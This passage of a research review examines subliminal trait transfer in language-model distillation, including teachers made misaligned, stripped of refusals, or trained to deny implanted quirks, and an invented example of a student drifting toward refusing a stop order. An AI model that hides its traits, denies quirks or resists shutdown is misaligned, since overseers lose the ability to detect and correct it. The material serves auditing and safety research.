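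The toy model also makes the student's job easier by giving it the exact auxiliary outputs, whereas hard-label distillation supplies only sampled text. Random noise is also a favorable input, since it transferred more of the skill than real digit images did in Li and colleagues' classifier. In Qwen, students named the cat in 90.8% of answers after training on number sequences, 63.1% after training on replies to random words, and 34.3% after training on answers to medical questions, compared with about 3% for the untrained model.

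Some of the digit classifier's limits do not carry over to Qwen. With very long hidden representations, transfer in the classifier collapsed even when every starting weight matched, mainly because the student's auxiliary head drifted. Brockers and colleagues expect trouble when the representation is longer than roughly 1,000 numbers, though they note that the threshold depends on the task and the training. Qwen's representation is more than three times that long, and Qwen still picks up the preference.

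Heads can also become compatible during training. Cloud and colleagues got transfer between different architectures only after distilling the student on the teacher's ordinary outputs. A language model distilled from fresh weights gets that kind of training across its whole vocabulary.

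## Language models pretrained from different starting weights

Language models that start from different random weights are still trained on similar text, which might make their output layers similar enough for a trait to pass from one model to the other. Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer through number lists between such models. Schrodi and colleagues later found modest transfer in a few cases, and Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models.

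Preferences had also passed from one model family to another through filtered answers to ordinary instructions. But Feng and colleagues note that follow-up work found the answers contained subtle traces of the preferences that people and language models could often spot. Lists of numbers leave much less room for such traces.

Tang and colleagues ran the largest test so far. Their teachers and students shared all, some or none of five things: starting weights, pretraining text, the order of that text, model size and architecture.

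### Models that share part of their history

Most of the models come from Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 300 billion tokens of English text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Each new run used a different random seed, which sets both the starting weights and how the software shuffles text into batches. At 160 million parameters there are also "data-seed" models, which change only the shuffling, and "weight-seed" models, which are supposed to change only the starting weights.

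Tang and colleagues found that the weight-seed models do not have different starting weights. A Pythia-160M model has 148 blocks of weights, 50 of which start out random. Those 50 blocks differ from the original model's in the copies saved before training but match them exactly in the copies saved one step later, which suggests that something reset them.

Tang and colleagues checked that training continued from the reset weights by looking at rows of the token table that correspond to no real token. Text never changes these rows, and training only shrinks them slightly. In the finished weight-seed models, they are scaled-down copies of the original model's rows.

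EleutherAI's *PolyPythias*, the public list of these models, describes the weight-seed versions as differing from the original only in their starting weights. A researcher who relied on that description would mistake transfer between models with the same starting weights for transfer between models with different ones. Tang and colleagues therefore trained two new models from different starting weights, using the original data order.

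They also retrained the original model with the same starting weights, data order and software version, but on 8 processors instead of EleutherAI's 32. Transfer between this copy and the original was only about as strong as between models that shared starting weights but saw the text in different orders. Small numerical differences probably built up over 143,000 training steps. Shared lineage, in which teacher and student descend from one finished model, is therefore a much stronger condition than shared random starting weights.

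The labeling error does not affect an earlier test of seeds, posted on the forum LessWrong, which used five Pythia models with 410 million parameters. The trait was a preference for entertainment topics, and the students trained on pairs of answers that the teacher had helped to select. Transfer occurred mainly among seeds 3 and 4, and students that shared a seed with their teacher showed no clear advantage. EleutherAI lists models that differ only in starting weights at just one size, 160 million parameters, so the 410-million-parameter models differ in both starting weights and data order.

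The LessWrong test may have picked up something peculiar to two unstable runs, so it is weak evidence about ordinary differences between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for outliers among all 50 Pythia runs and found two, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters. Both had spikes in their training loss and sudden drops in accuracy.

The other family Tang and colleagues used is a set of OLMo models with about a billion parameters, which share an architecture but were trained on different text collections (Dolma 1.7, DCLM or C4).

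### Counting students that beat every control

These base models continue text and do not follow instructions, so Tang and colleagues could not simply prompt a teacher to love dogs. Instead, they fine-tuned it on 50 sentence openings such as "My favorite animal is the", each followed by the animal's name. The students then trained on the teacher's filtered number lists as in the earlier experiments, mostly with LoRA, whose role in subliminal learning other groups dispute. A student's score is the average probability it gives the animal's name after 50 other openings. Control students trained the same way on numbers the teacher generated before fine-tuning.

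Results varied widely with the training settings. For most pairs of models, Tang and colleagues trained ten teachers and tested each with at least 30 student settings, with one control student per setting. They call a run an exceedance if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student for the same pair and animal.

Some students beat all their controls by luck. In a pair with 300 students and 30 controls, if the teacher's preference made no difference and all settings behaved alike, each student would have a 1 in 31 chance of beating all 30 controls, so about ten of the 300 would do it.

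Settings differ, so Tang and colleagues estimated the effect of luck with a permutation test, which shuffles labels. In a typical case, eleven students share a pair and a setting, ten with a biased teacher and one control. The researchers gave the control label to one of the eleven at random and did the same for every other setting. They then found the new highest "control" and counted again how many other students scored above it.

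In each of the ten conditions below, none of the 20,000 shuffled counts reached the real one, which gives a p-value of about 0.00005. The 95th percentile of the shuffled counts was between 2% and 6% of runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain among those runs (points) | Largest gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Pythia-160M** | | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
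| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo-1B** | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Across sizes and architectures** | | | |
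| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

The gains are measured in percentage points of probability over the matched control and include only the runs that beat every control. In the Pythia row where both starting weights and data order differ, 81% of runs did not beat every control, so the median gain of 0.8 points overstates what a typical student acquired.

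Even among the successful runs, most gains in that row were only small in percentage points. Without preference training, the 160-million models gave the candidate animals probabilities between 0.11% and 1.24%, so a gain of 0.8 points could double a student's probability of naming an animal and still leave it at about one in fifty answers. Most of the teachers that preferred dogs gave "dog" a probability above 99%. Gains also varied by animal, with a median of 5.6 points for dogs and 0.4 for pigs.

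The test shows that some combination of teacher and student settings passes the preference on. It doesn't show how often a developer's own settings would pass it on, because the percentages depend on which settings Tang and colleagues chose.

An exceedance may not always mean transfer. The count covers only the upper end of the results, so it would also rise if a teacher's numbers merely spread students' preferences more widely than the control numbers did. The controls also differ from the other students in more than the trait, because fine-tuning taught the teachers to stop early. The median dog teacher wrote about 1.9 numbers per list, compared with 12.8 for the untuned model.

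Tang and colleagues partly answer both. In the two cases where cross-model transfer was large enough to measure across ten animals, the students' probability for "dog" rose by 4.2 and 3.3 points, and no other animal's rose by more than 0.1. A general disturbance would probably have changed the other animals' probabilities too.

### What a shared start adds

Averaged over all runs and animals, same-model Pythia pairs, which share both starting weights and data order, gained 34.3 points more than pairs that shared neither. Sharing only the starting weights helped much less, adding an average of 6.8 points for the dog preference. Sharing only the data order did not significantly improve the average gain.

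In OLMo, shared starting weights made no detectable difference when the text differed. Twelve of the fifteen OLMo pairs of different models showed significant transfer when tested individually. The other three all had a teacher pretrained on Dolma.

This only partly fits the shared-start argument, which doesn't predict that unrelated models would so often acquire the teacher's particular animal preference. Something models learn in ordinary pretraining must partly make up for their different starting weights. Compatible output heads are a candidate, since Brockers and colleagues found that they mattered most in their digit classifier, but Tang and colleagues did not test this.

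Transfer also depends on how long the student trains. In Pythia, transfer within one model peaked after 3 to 10 passes through the data and then declined, while average transfer between different models was still rising after 20. Tang and colleagues made 72 comparisons in which the teacher and its numbers stayed fixed and only the student model changed. In 70, the teacher's own model acquired more at every measured step. In the other two, the different model overtook it partway through.

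Such long training also damages the students' ability to model ordinary text. Many of the strongest cross-model results in Pythia come from students damaged in this way, although transfer was detectable after much shorter training. A developer would not normally train a student until its language got worse, so the large gains in the table may not carry over to practice. The OLMo results are better evidence, since training there barely affected language ability.

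### Soft labels and the animal's own name

For their soft-label experiments, Tang and colleagues instilled preferences less directly, by fine-tuning each teacher on about 8,000 synthetic documents that mentioned in passing how widely people love an animal, usually bears. Control students learned from a placebo teacher fine-tuned on similar documents that named no animals.

The students then learned by on-policy distillation, continuing passages of ordinary text from the Pile. A filter removed any continuation that named an animal, so it did not count toward the loss. The filter removed about 25% of the students' continuations and about 4% of the controls'. The students' share grew during training as they wrote about the animal more often.

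With this method, every student in tests among ten Pythia-160M models preferred the teacher's animal more than its control did, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. Between different models, including some from different families such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs. The four failures all had a teacher with at least a billion parameters and Pythia-160M as the student. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student's preference for bears increased more with the teacher built on a different model than with one built on the student's own base model. In 5 of those 13, the teacher built on a different model had the weaker preference for bears.

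Much of the transfer probably isn't subliminal, because the loss still included the teacher's probabilities for "bear", and a student could learn the preference directly from those. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that lineage does not matter.

Removing animal names from the loss left some transfer between two copies of Pythia-160M, but almost none from a Pythia-160M teacher to a Pythia-410M student. This is only one pair of different models and one version of the loss, but it suggests that soft labels transfer a preference from one model to a different one mainly through words that name the preference.

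Within Pythia-160M, removing the names of other animals, trees and colors also cut their transfer sharply without ending it, except for pine, which transferred weakly to begin with and kept most of that transfer. Developers can remove a trait's vocabulary only if they know it in advance.

The strength of a teacher's preference is a poor guide to how much of it a soft-label student will acquire. Tang and colleagues rewrote the bear documents so that the sentences about bears came at either the start or the end of each document. The two kinds of teacher preferred bears about equally strongly, but students of the "start" teachers inherited far less of the preference. Writing those sentences in the first person produced the most biased teachers and the least transfer. These experiments used one animal and one model, and Tang and colleagues expect the size and perhaps the direction of such effects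 to change in other settings.

Transfer also needed little distinct text. Students trained repeatedly on a few hundred passages acquired about 90% as much as students trained on 20,000.

### When a model becomes able to teach and to learn

Pythia's developers saved copies of each model throughout pretraining, so Tang and colleagues could use an early copy as the teacher and a late one as the student, or the reverse. In the hard-label experiments, they took 13 copies of a model, saved between steps 75,000 and 143,000, and tried every teacher-student pairing. Transfer was weak when both copies came from early in that range, then rose sharply at a later point that varied by model. The early teachers already held their preference almost perfectly, so weak teachers do not explain the delay.

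A simple formula describes most of these results. Let $M_{ts}$ be the average gain when the copy from step $t$ teaches the copy from step $s$. Then

$$M_{ts} \approx a_t\, b_s$$

where $a_t$ measures how well the copy from step $t$ transmits a preference and $b_s$ how readily the copy from step $s$ acquires one. Across thirteen such grids in Pythia, this product explains 85% to 97% of the variation. Adding a term that favors copies from nearby steps raises this to between 95% and 98%. The fuller formula also worked for three of four OLMo models.

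As an invented example of the formula, suppose an early copy has $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.1$, and a late copy has $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.9$. When the early copy teaches itself, the gain is 0.06, which looks like a failure. The gain is 0.54 when the early copy teaches the late one, but only 0.08 when the late copy teaches the early one.

Pythia-160M at step 85,000 behaved like the early copy in this example. It passed on more of a preference to later copies than to itself, and it acquired little from any teacher. A developer who checks a teacher by distilling it into a copy of itself could therefore wrongly conclude that the teacher transmits nothing, when the copy is a poor learner.

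Differences of this kind also appear between finished models. Three Pythia models that differed in both starting weights and data order all passed more of the dog preference to the original Pythia-160M than to one another. Among the OLMo models, the one trained on C4 was a comparatively strong teacher, and the one trained on Dolma was a comparatively strong learner. With so few models, it is hard to tell whether these are stable properties of the models.

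Tang and colleagues made 33 soft-label grids from copies saved at pretraining steps 2,000 to 143,000. In every grid, a teacher from step 2,000 passed the preference on to students from later steps. A student from step 2,000 acquired almost nothing from later teachers, even though those teachers held the preference more strongly. By step 4,000, students could acquire the preference. In three grids that also included step 1,000, teachers from that step transmitted almost nothing, so the ability to transmit the preference seems to appear between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the ability to acquire it between steps 2,000 and 4,000.

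Both abilities appear much earlier here than in the hard-label grids, but the teachers learned their preferences in different ways, so soft labels may not be the reason.

The timing roughly matches the period in which a Pythia model learns language. van der Wal and colleagues found that the models begin to give non-random answers to test questions around step 1,000, and that their internal representations of grammar and meaning are close to their final quality by about step 10,000. One step covers about two million tokens, so step 4,000 comes after roughly 8 billion tokens, or less than 3% of pretraining. A student that has barely learned language has little ability to express a preference for bears, and perhaps no structure that the teacher's signal could act on.

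A student with fresh weights would start out even less receptive than the copy from step 2,000. But distillation into fresh weights takes roughly as much text as pretraining, so the student would pass the equivalent of step 4,000 early and spend most of its training able to acquire what the teacher transmits.

Tang and colleagues did not test students that started distillation with fresh weights; all of theirs had first been pretrained on ordinary text. If a fresh student's output head comes to match its teacher's during distillation, the student could be more receptive than any unrelated model in the table.

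The traits were also simple ones, such as preferences for animals, trees and colors, which the teachers showed when suitably prompted. Most of the detailed work used base models with 160 million parameters. A complex trait may not transfer to an unrelated student in the same way.

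## Misaligned and secret-keeping teachers

Hidden resistance would be a more complicated trait than a fondness for dogs, because it could affect many kinds of task and might not show in ordinary use. Three studies from 2026 come closer to this case. Two use teachers that give harmful answers, and one uses teachers that have an odd behavior and deny having it. In nearly all the runs, teacher and student share a lineage.

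### A teacher that only scores the student's text

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of harmful example can make it behave badly on unrelated prompts, an effect called emergent misalignment. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) used this effect to create misaligned teachers in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They generated harmful examples for twelve combinations of subject (medicine, finance or sports) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarizing), and fine-tuned one teacher on each combination. Each student started as a copy of its teacher's original aligned model.

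The distillation prompts were 240 ordinary questions on 29 subjects, with up to five teacher answers to each. A judge model removed any answer that looked harmful, using a stricter threshold than the one later used to score the students. One set of students then learned from the remaining answers by hard-label distillation and another by soft-label distillation.

A third set of students learned by on-policy distillation. For each token a student wrote, the teacher supplied only its own probability for that token. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments, students also received the teacher's probabilities for tokens they had not written.

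If $p$ is the student's probability for the token it wrote and $q$ is the teacher's, the loss at that token is $\log p - \log q$. Training makes a token more likely when this number is negative and less likely when it is positive. Suppose an agent has just received a stop order, and the two models give these probabilities to the first word of the reply:

| Word the student writes | Student's $p$ | Teacher's $q$ | ln($p$/$q$) | Effect of training |
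| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.29 | Less likely |
| Finishing | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | No change |
| Refusing | 0.10 | 0.30 | −1.10 | More likely |

The student moves toward refusing even though the teacher never writes a refusal. Deleting the student's refusals before each update might not prevent this, because updating on the remaining "Stopping" replies makes that reply slightly less likely.

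Askin and colleagues found that misalignment did pass this way, and more strongly than through the teacher's own text. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge model rated coherent but misaligned, averaged over all twelve teachers and twelve kinds of test prompt.

| Model | Teacher | Hard-label student | Soft-label student | Student that only received scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
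| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1 | 29.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5 | 26.3 | 36.0 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8 | 27.1 | 39.7 | 38.9 |

They also tested whether the student was only amplifying its own occasional bad answers. Before each update, the judge model removed those answers, leaving 80 to 85% of the student's answers. The students ended up about as misaligned as they did without the filter: 39.6% with it against 39.3% without it for Llama, 37.6% against 36.8% for Qwen, and 33.8% against 34.4% for OLMo.

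The subject of the text mattered much more. Four of the Llama teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time. Their students that received only scores did so 67.2% of the time after training on the ordinary questions and 24.5% after training on competition math, even though the math run had over six times as many answers and twice as many training steps. The ordinary questions included requests for advice, where an answer can be slightly bad and still pass a filter, so "unrelated data" describes the math better than the questions.

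Even training on math raised misalignment. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities on the dataset's own correct solutions, which no misaligned model had written, reached 21.8%, compared with 6.7% for the original model. Some of the rise could come from fine-tuning itself, because the math comparison has no control student that learned from an aligned teacher.

Askin and colleagues also varied which model wrote the text and which supplied the probabilities. When a Qwen teacher misaligned on medical tutoring supplied the probabilities, its student gave misaligned answers 52.8% of the time if the same teacher had written the text and 51.7% if a model misaligned on sports summaries had written it. When the sports teacher supplied the probabilities, the figures were 16.4% for its own text and 12.8% for the other model's. The probabilities therefore affected the student more than the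 text did, so a developer who checks only the text is missing the more important part.

With the same method, an aligned teacher reduced misaligned answers from 75.3% to 3.3% in Llama students and from 70.1% to 0.4% in Qwen students, even when the training text consisted of the harmful examples that had misaligned them. However, these students began distillation with the weights of a misaligned model, much like the copy of the reference model in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Askin and colleagues report no relearning test, so the training may only have suppressed the misalignment.

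### How much harmful compliance gets through

Chat models learn late in training to refuse harmful requests. Deference is another restraint usually added late, so a teacher that has partly lost its tendency to refuse is a useful comparison. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened teachers' refusal by different amounts and measured how much of the loss reached a student.

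Their teachers were Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Refusal in such models depends largely on one direction in the activations, and a steering vector along that direction can weaken refusal. At each of five steering strengths, the teacher answered harmless prompts drawn from a set of 1,000. A copy of the original model was then fine-tuned on those answers with LoRA. A control student learned from the unsteered teacher's answers to the same prompts. A judge model then counted how often each teacher and student complied with 100 harmful requests.

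They define the transfer ratio as the student's extra compliance divided by the teacher's:

$$\tau = \frac{S_{\text{steered}} - S_{\text{control}}}{T_{\text{steered}} - T_{\text{unsteered}}}$$

$S$ and $T$ are the students' and teachers' compliance rates. At the greatest strength, the Qwen teacher's compliance rose from 4% to 92%, and its student complied with 60% of the requests, compared with 6% for the control. The ratio is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61.

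| Steering strength | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (control) | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

The Qwen student's compliance rose steadily with its teacher's, but the Llama-2 student's barely rose until its teacher had lost nearly all its restraint. Konig and colleagues think Llama-2's stronger safety training explains the threshold, but they didn't test this. With 100 requests, 5% and 2% are too close to tell apart, but the jump to 25% (95% confidence interval 17.5% to 34.3%) is clear. At the greatest strength, 19% of the Llama-2 teacher's answers were degenerate, so the 33% is less reliable.

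Konig and colleagues did not steer a teacher along a random direction for comparison, so part of the effect might come from disturbing the teacher in any way. Still, the Llama-2 result is a warning that a well-behaved student is poor evidence of a well-behaved teacher. The student refused 95% of harmful requests, but its teacher complied with nearly half.

### Teachers that deny their quirks

The teachers in both studies misbehaved openly. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, used teachers trained to keep a secret. A future model might pass safety tests because it recognizes that it is being tested, and they suggest distilling such a model into a weaker one. If the misalignment passes to the student, the student may be worse at hiding it, and testing the student would then give evidence about the teacher. If it doesn't pass,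 the developer gains a more capable model without the misalignment. The paper also explores this second possibility, using math skills.

No available model evades tests in this way, so they used the nearest substitute. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, or quirks. One version flatters every user, another subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another invents citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety. All of them play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

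Sheshadri and colleagues implanted the quirk in half of these models by fine-tuning them on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it. They then trained the models not to admit the quirk when questioned. This second stage added a new LoRA update and kept the update that carried the quirk frozen, so the models learned to deny a quirk that training had left in place. In that respect, they are a clear example of suppression.

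These models also differ from a model with hidden resistance because training stopped them only from admitting their quirks, and they still act on those quirks in the right circumstances. A model with hidden resistance would also have stopped resisting, at least wherever its developers looked.

Prasanna and colleagues distilled the 14 teachers that had learned their quirks from documents and their denials from examples of suitable answers. Before the denial training, models of this kind readily described their quirks. Models that had learned a quirk from sample conversations rarely did, which suggests that they had the quirk but could not report it.

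Each teacher answered prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests. The student was Llama 3.3 70B, the model from which all the teachers came, and it trained for 2,000 steps of 16 answers each. Storing the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary would have taken too much memory, so the student learned from the 20 most likely tokens at each position and one combined figure for the rest:

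$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{20} p_k \log q_k - (1-s)\log\Big(1 - \sum_{k=1}^{20} q_k\Big)$$

In this formula, $p_k$ is the teacher's probability for token $k$, $q_k$ is the student's, and $s$ is the sum of the teacher's 20 probabilities. If $s$ is 0.97, the student learns to leave a total of 0.03 for the other tokens but can divide it among them in any way. In a separate comparison, training on the text alone produced fewer confessions, especially for quirks that rarely appeared in the teachers' answers.

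### Confession rates

An answer counts as a confession if it mentions the quirk, but not if it only shows it. Prasanna and colleagues asked each model 50 questions, such as "What makes you different from other AI assistants?", four times each, and a judge model that knew the quirk marked each of the 200 answers. They did this under each of three system prompts. The plain prompt gives only the model's name and maker. The honesty prompt adds that the model has a secret goal and should be open about it. The direct prompt tells the model to state its goal plainly and never deny having one.

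| System prompt | Teachers, tested once | Teachers, expected best of 35 tests | Students, best of 35 checkpoints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 4.4% | 6.1% | 16.1% |
| Honesty | 6.9% | 9.5% | 40.2% |
| Direct | 21.8% | 26.3% | 64.7% |

These are averages over the 14 quirks. Each student's figure is the highest rate among 35 copies saved during training. Prasanna and colleagues chose the highest because a developer looking for evidence would test every saved copy and act on the most revealing one.

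Taking a maximum favors the students, since the highest of 35 noisy measurements is usually above the true rate. To correct for this, the middle column shows the highest rate among 35 resamples of each teacher's answers, averaged over 1,000 repetitions. The teachers' rates rise by only a few points, so noise explains little of the gap.

However, a developer who did not know the quirk would not know which copy was the most revealing. Prasanna and colleagues tested this only partly, because they used the true quirk to choose which copy of the student their auditor model saw. The auditor itself did not know the quirk and had no list to choose from. Given three answers under the direct prompt, it named at least the right topic in 78% of trials for students, compared with 38% for teachers.

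The students' advantage shrank when the auditor saw more answers. With 20 answers, the auditor identified at least the topic in 87% of trials for students and 80% for teachers. With 50 answers under the direct prompt, it described the quirk exactly in 49% of trials for students and 62% for teachers. The students tended to reveal the topic without the details. Students of the teacher that praises only Anthropic researchers often admitted being positive toward AI safety researchers in general, much as students in Zhao and Zhong's experiments acquired a neighboring preference.

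A prompt that says a model has a secret goal might also lead a model without one to invent one. Prasanna and colleagues therefore distilled a control student from Llama 3.1 70B, which has no implanted quirk and shares its pretrained base with the student. They scored the control student's answers against all 14 quirks. For 12 quirks, its highest rate under the direct prompt was at most 1.5%. The other two, trying to make users emotionally attached and promoting itself, both reached 16.5%, compared with 100% and 97%, respectively, in students with those quirks.

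The control student's false confessions came mostly from the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B already matched those two quirks in 9% and 6.5% of answers before any distillation, because it often claimed to have a goal of maximizing user engagement. The auditor model did worse than the quirk-by-quirk scores suggest. After 50 answers under the direct prompt, it correctly concluded that the model had no quirk in only 18% of trials for the control student and 8% for the original Llama 3.3 70B. A developer who relied on such an auditor would wrongly flag many models that have no quirk.

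### The quirk closest to deference

One of the 14 quirks is deferring to users even when they are wrong, by agreeing with small errors and affirming large ones. It is the closest of them to the deference a developer might want to pass on, but it extends to any user, not just authorized overseers, and could make a model obey someone it should not.

Prasanna and colleagues plot the confession rates for this quirk but do not give exact figures, though their control student's rate was at most 1.5%. They also quote a distilled student that, when asked the general question about what makes the model different, confessed that its main goal was being "maximally agreeable and accommodating to users" even when corrections would help. This closely matches the implanted quirk.

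Sheshadri and colleagues tested how easily the quirk shows in behavior by having an AI agent investigate the models without knowing their quirks. With ordinary chat, the agent identified deference to users in 17 of 64 runs. When it could also read summaries of long test conversations between the model and another system, it succeeded in 41 of 64. This improvement fits a habit that appears more reliably when a user says something wrong and insists on it over several turns than when a user asks a short question about the model's nature.

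### Where the students' knowledge came from

The students might simply have inferred their teachers' quirks from the training answers. The teacher that flatters everyone does so even when answering everyday requests, and a judge model flagged over 80% of its answers as showing the quirk, compared with about 0.01% for the teacher that praises only Anthropic researchers. Quirks that appeared more often in the training answers also led to more confessions, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.86 depending on the system prompt.

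Prasanna and colleagues tested this by removing every flagged answer and distilling again. They used hard labels for both the filtered and unfiltered versions to rule out a leak like the one in the tree stories. Confession rates did not change significantly. They conclude that the quirks passed mostly through subliminal learning.

One teacher becomes increasingly excitable as a conversation continues. Each training example contained only one reply, so the data could not show this change. Students of this teacher still confessed to it in over 80% of answers under the direct prompt, compared with 22.5% for the teacher. Six training answers attributed such behavior to another character, but removing them did not lower confession rates.

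A filter can remove only what its judge recognizes, though, and some quirks may leave a tone in the text that isn't obvious in any single answer. The result for flattery depends more on the filter than the result for growing enthusiasm does, because most of the flattery answers showed the quirk.

### Confessions that rise and then fall

For most quirks, the students confessed more as training went on. For a few, confessions rose quickly and then declined. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that the student learns the quirk first and only later learns to keep quiet about it. The decline largely disappeared when the teachers had never received denial training, which is good evidence that the students were learning the denial as well as the quirk.

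These students trained on about 32,000 answers, far less text than a student with fresh weights would need. If the same order holds over a longer run, a student could talk openly about its quirk early in training but finish with both the quirk and the habit of denying it. Prasanna and colleagues did not test fresh weights, and the lack of a shared starting point might prevent either the quirk or the denial from passing to the student.

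### Two cases with few confessions

When Prasanna and colleagues trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same data, its average confession rate under the direct prompt was only 18%, compared with 65% for the larger students and 22% for the teachers. They think this suggests that the transfer depends on a shared pretrained base, as Cloud and colleagues had found for simpler traits. Consistent with this, a student based on Llama 3.1 70B, which shares the teachers' pretraining but not their later training, still reached 63%.

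But the 8B model differs from the teachers in size as well as in starting weights, and a smaller model may be worse at describing itself. An unrelated 70-billion-parameter student would separate the effect of size from that of starting weights. Prasanna and colleagues now favor distilling a suspect model into a checkpoint of itself from before its reinforcement learning. They accept that this weakens their original proposal, because such a checkpoint may already be able to recognize tests.

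The other weak case involved teachers trained to conceal by a different method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which uses examples of both wanted and unwanted answers and trains a model away from the unwanted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that KTO produced models much more reluctant to confess. In Prasanna and colleagues' tests, the KTO teachers confessed in 0.3% of answers under the direct prompt, and their students' best rate averaged 7%. Four quirks accounted for most of the students' confessions, led by emotional attachment at 38%, and the other ten averaged about 2%. Some of the confessions to emotional attachment are probably false, since the control student's rate for that quirk was 16.5%.

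Prasanna and colleagues offer two explanations. KTO may have made the teachers' habit of concealing their quirks so strong that it passed to the students faster than knowledge of the quirks did. Or KTO may have damaged the teachers' knowledge of their quirks, so the students picked up a behavior they could not describe.

They lean toward the explanation that the KTO teachers' knowledge was damaged. They used a tool that turns a model's activations into short descriptions, applying it where the text had just begun to discuss a secret. The descriptions named the quirk 32% to 41% of the time for the teachers with ordinary denial training and 5% to 6% for the KTO teachers. The KTO teachers also showed their quirks at odd moments. For example, when asked to improve a sentence about a restaurant's prices, the animal welfare teacher also asked whether the user had looked into where the restaurant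 got its ingredients.

However, some students of KTO teachers also confessed more at first and less later, which fits their learning to conceal. Prasanna and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. The teachers may also have been faulty. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an average of 11.2% of their KTO training pairs contained a user's message where the model's answer should have been, and they retrained all the affected models. Prasanna and colleagues do not specify which version they used, and the faulty version could account for some of the strange answers.

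### What a silent student can mean

A student that never confesses may have no quirk, may have acquired the quirk without being able to describe it, or may have acquired both the quirk and the habit of denying it. The confession rate is zero in all three cases because it counts only what the model says about itself. A high rate is more informative, provided that a control student distilled from a teacher without the quirk has a low one.

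An invented example shows how much the value of silence depends on the teacher. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that a teacher has a hidden trait. If the trait is absent, its student is silent 95% of the time. If the trait is present, and the teacher is like those with ordinary denial training, the student is silent 20% of the time. After a silent result, the chance that the trait is present is

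$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.20}{0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.17$$

If the teacher is like the KTO teachers and its student is silent 80% of the time even when the trait is present, the answer is 0.46, and the developer has learned almost nothing. The developer usually cannot tell which kind of teacher it has.

Some traits may not reach the student's answers at all. Prasanna and colleagues distilled a backdoored model on data that never triggered the backdoor, and the student did not acquire it. They expect transfer to fail in general when a teacher's misalignment is neither visible in its answers nor active in its internal processing while it writes them. Resistance that appears only when someone orders a shutdown might fail to transfer for this reason. The student would then reveal no resistance because it had not acquired any, so the developer could not learn of the teacher's resistance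 from the student.

Looking at the internal signs may work better. The more often the activation descriptions mentioned a teacher's quirk, the more often its student confessed, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.89. Prasanna and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might therefore learn no more from distillation than from reading the teacher's activations directly. Testing the student's behavior would also help, since a student that agrees with a user's obvious errors has the quirk of deferring to users, whether or not it can say so.

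## Distillation meant to carry skills but not traits

Prasanna and colleagues also tested the second use they had proposed for distillation, giving a weaker but trusted model a suspect model's skills without its hidden trait.

Prasanna and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen3-30B as the suspect teacher and Llama 3.3 70B as the trusted student. The skill was olympiad mathematics, at which the student was weaker despite being larger. A system prompt gave the teacher a strong preference for owls, wolves or elephants, which stood in for misalignment. The researchers also tried making teachers misaligned by fine-tuning, but those teachers lost too much mathematical ability to be useful.

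The student trained on 16,000 of the teacher's answers, 60% of them to everyday requests from Alpaca and 40% to olympiad problems. A filter removed every answer that contained the animal's name or one of 20 related words, and a judge model removed any others that seemed to hint at the animal. The olympiad answers carried the skill, but on their own they passed on little of the preference, perhaps because a mathematics problem leaves little freedom in how to answer. The preference therefore came through the everyday answers.

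After training, the student named the teacher's animal as its favorite 34% of the time, up from about 1%. Its accuracy on test problems, all of which the teacher had solved, rose from 40% to 77%. Roughly 15% of that gain came from learning to put the answer in the required format.

The preference passed between two model families that share no starting weights. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that an animal preference is simple enough to transfer this way, and that the student may have learned a tendency to say the animal's name more than a liking for the animal. Some of the 34% may also come from hints that the filter missed, as in earlier tests between model families.

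### What each remedy costs

Prasanna and colleagues then changed the training in several ways to keep the mathematical skill while removing the preference. The figures are averages over the three animals.

| Change to the training | Names the teacher's animal | Olympiad accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34% | 77% |
| Repeating 1,000 examples 16 times | 2% | About the same |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 22% | 78% |
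| Paraphrasing the answers in chunks | 11% | 73% |
| Paraphrasing the answers whole | 5% | 53% |
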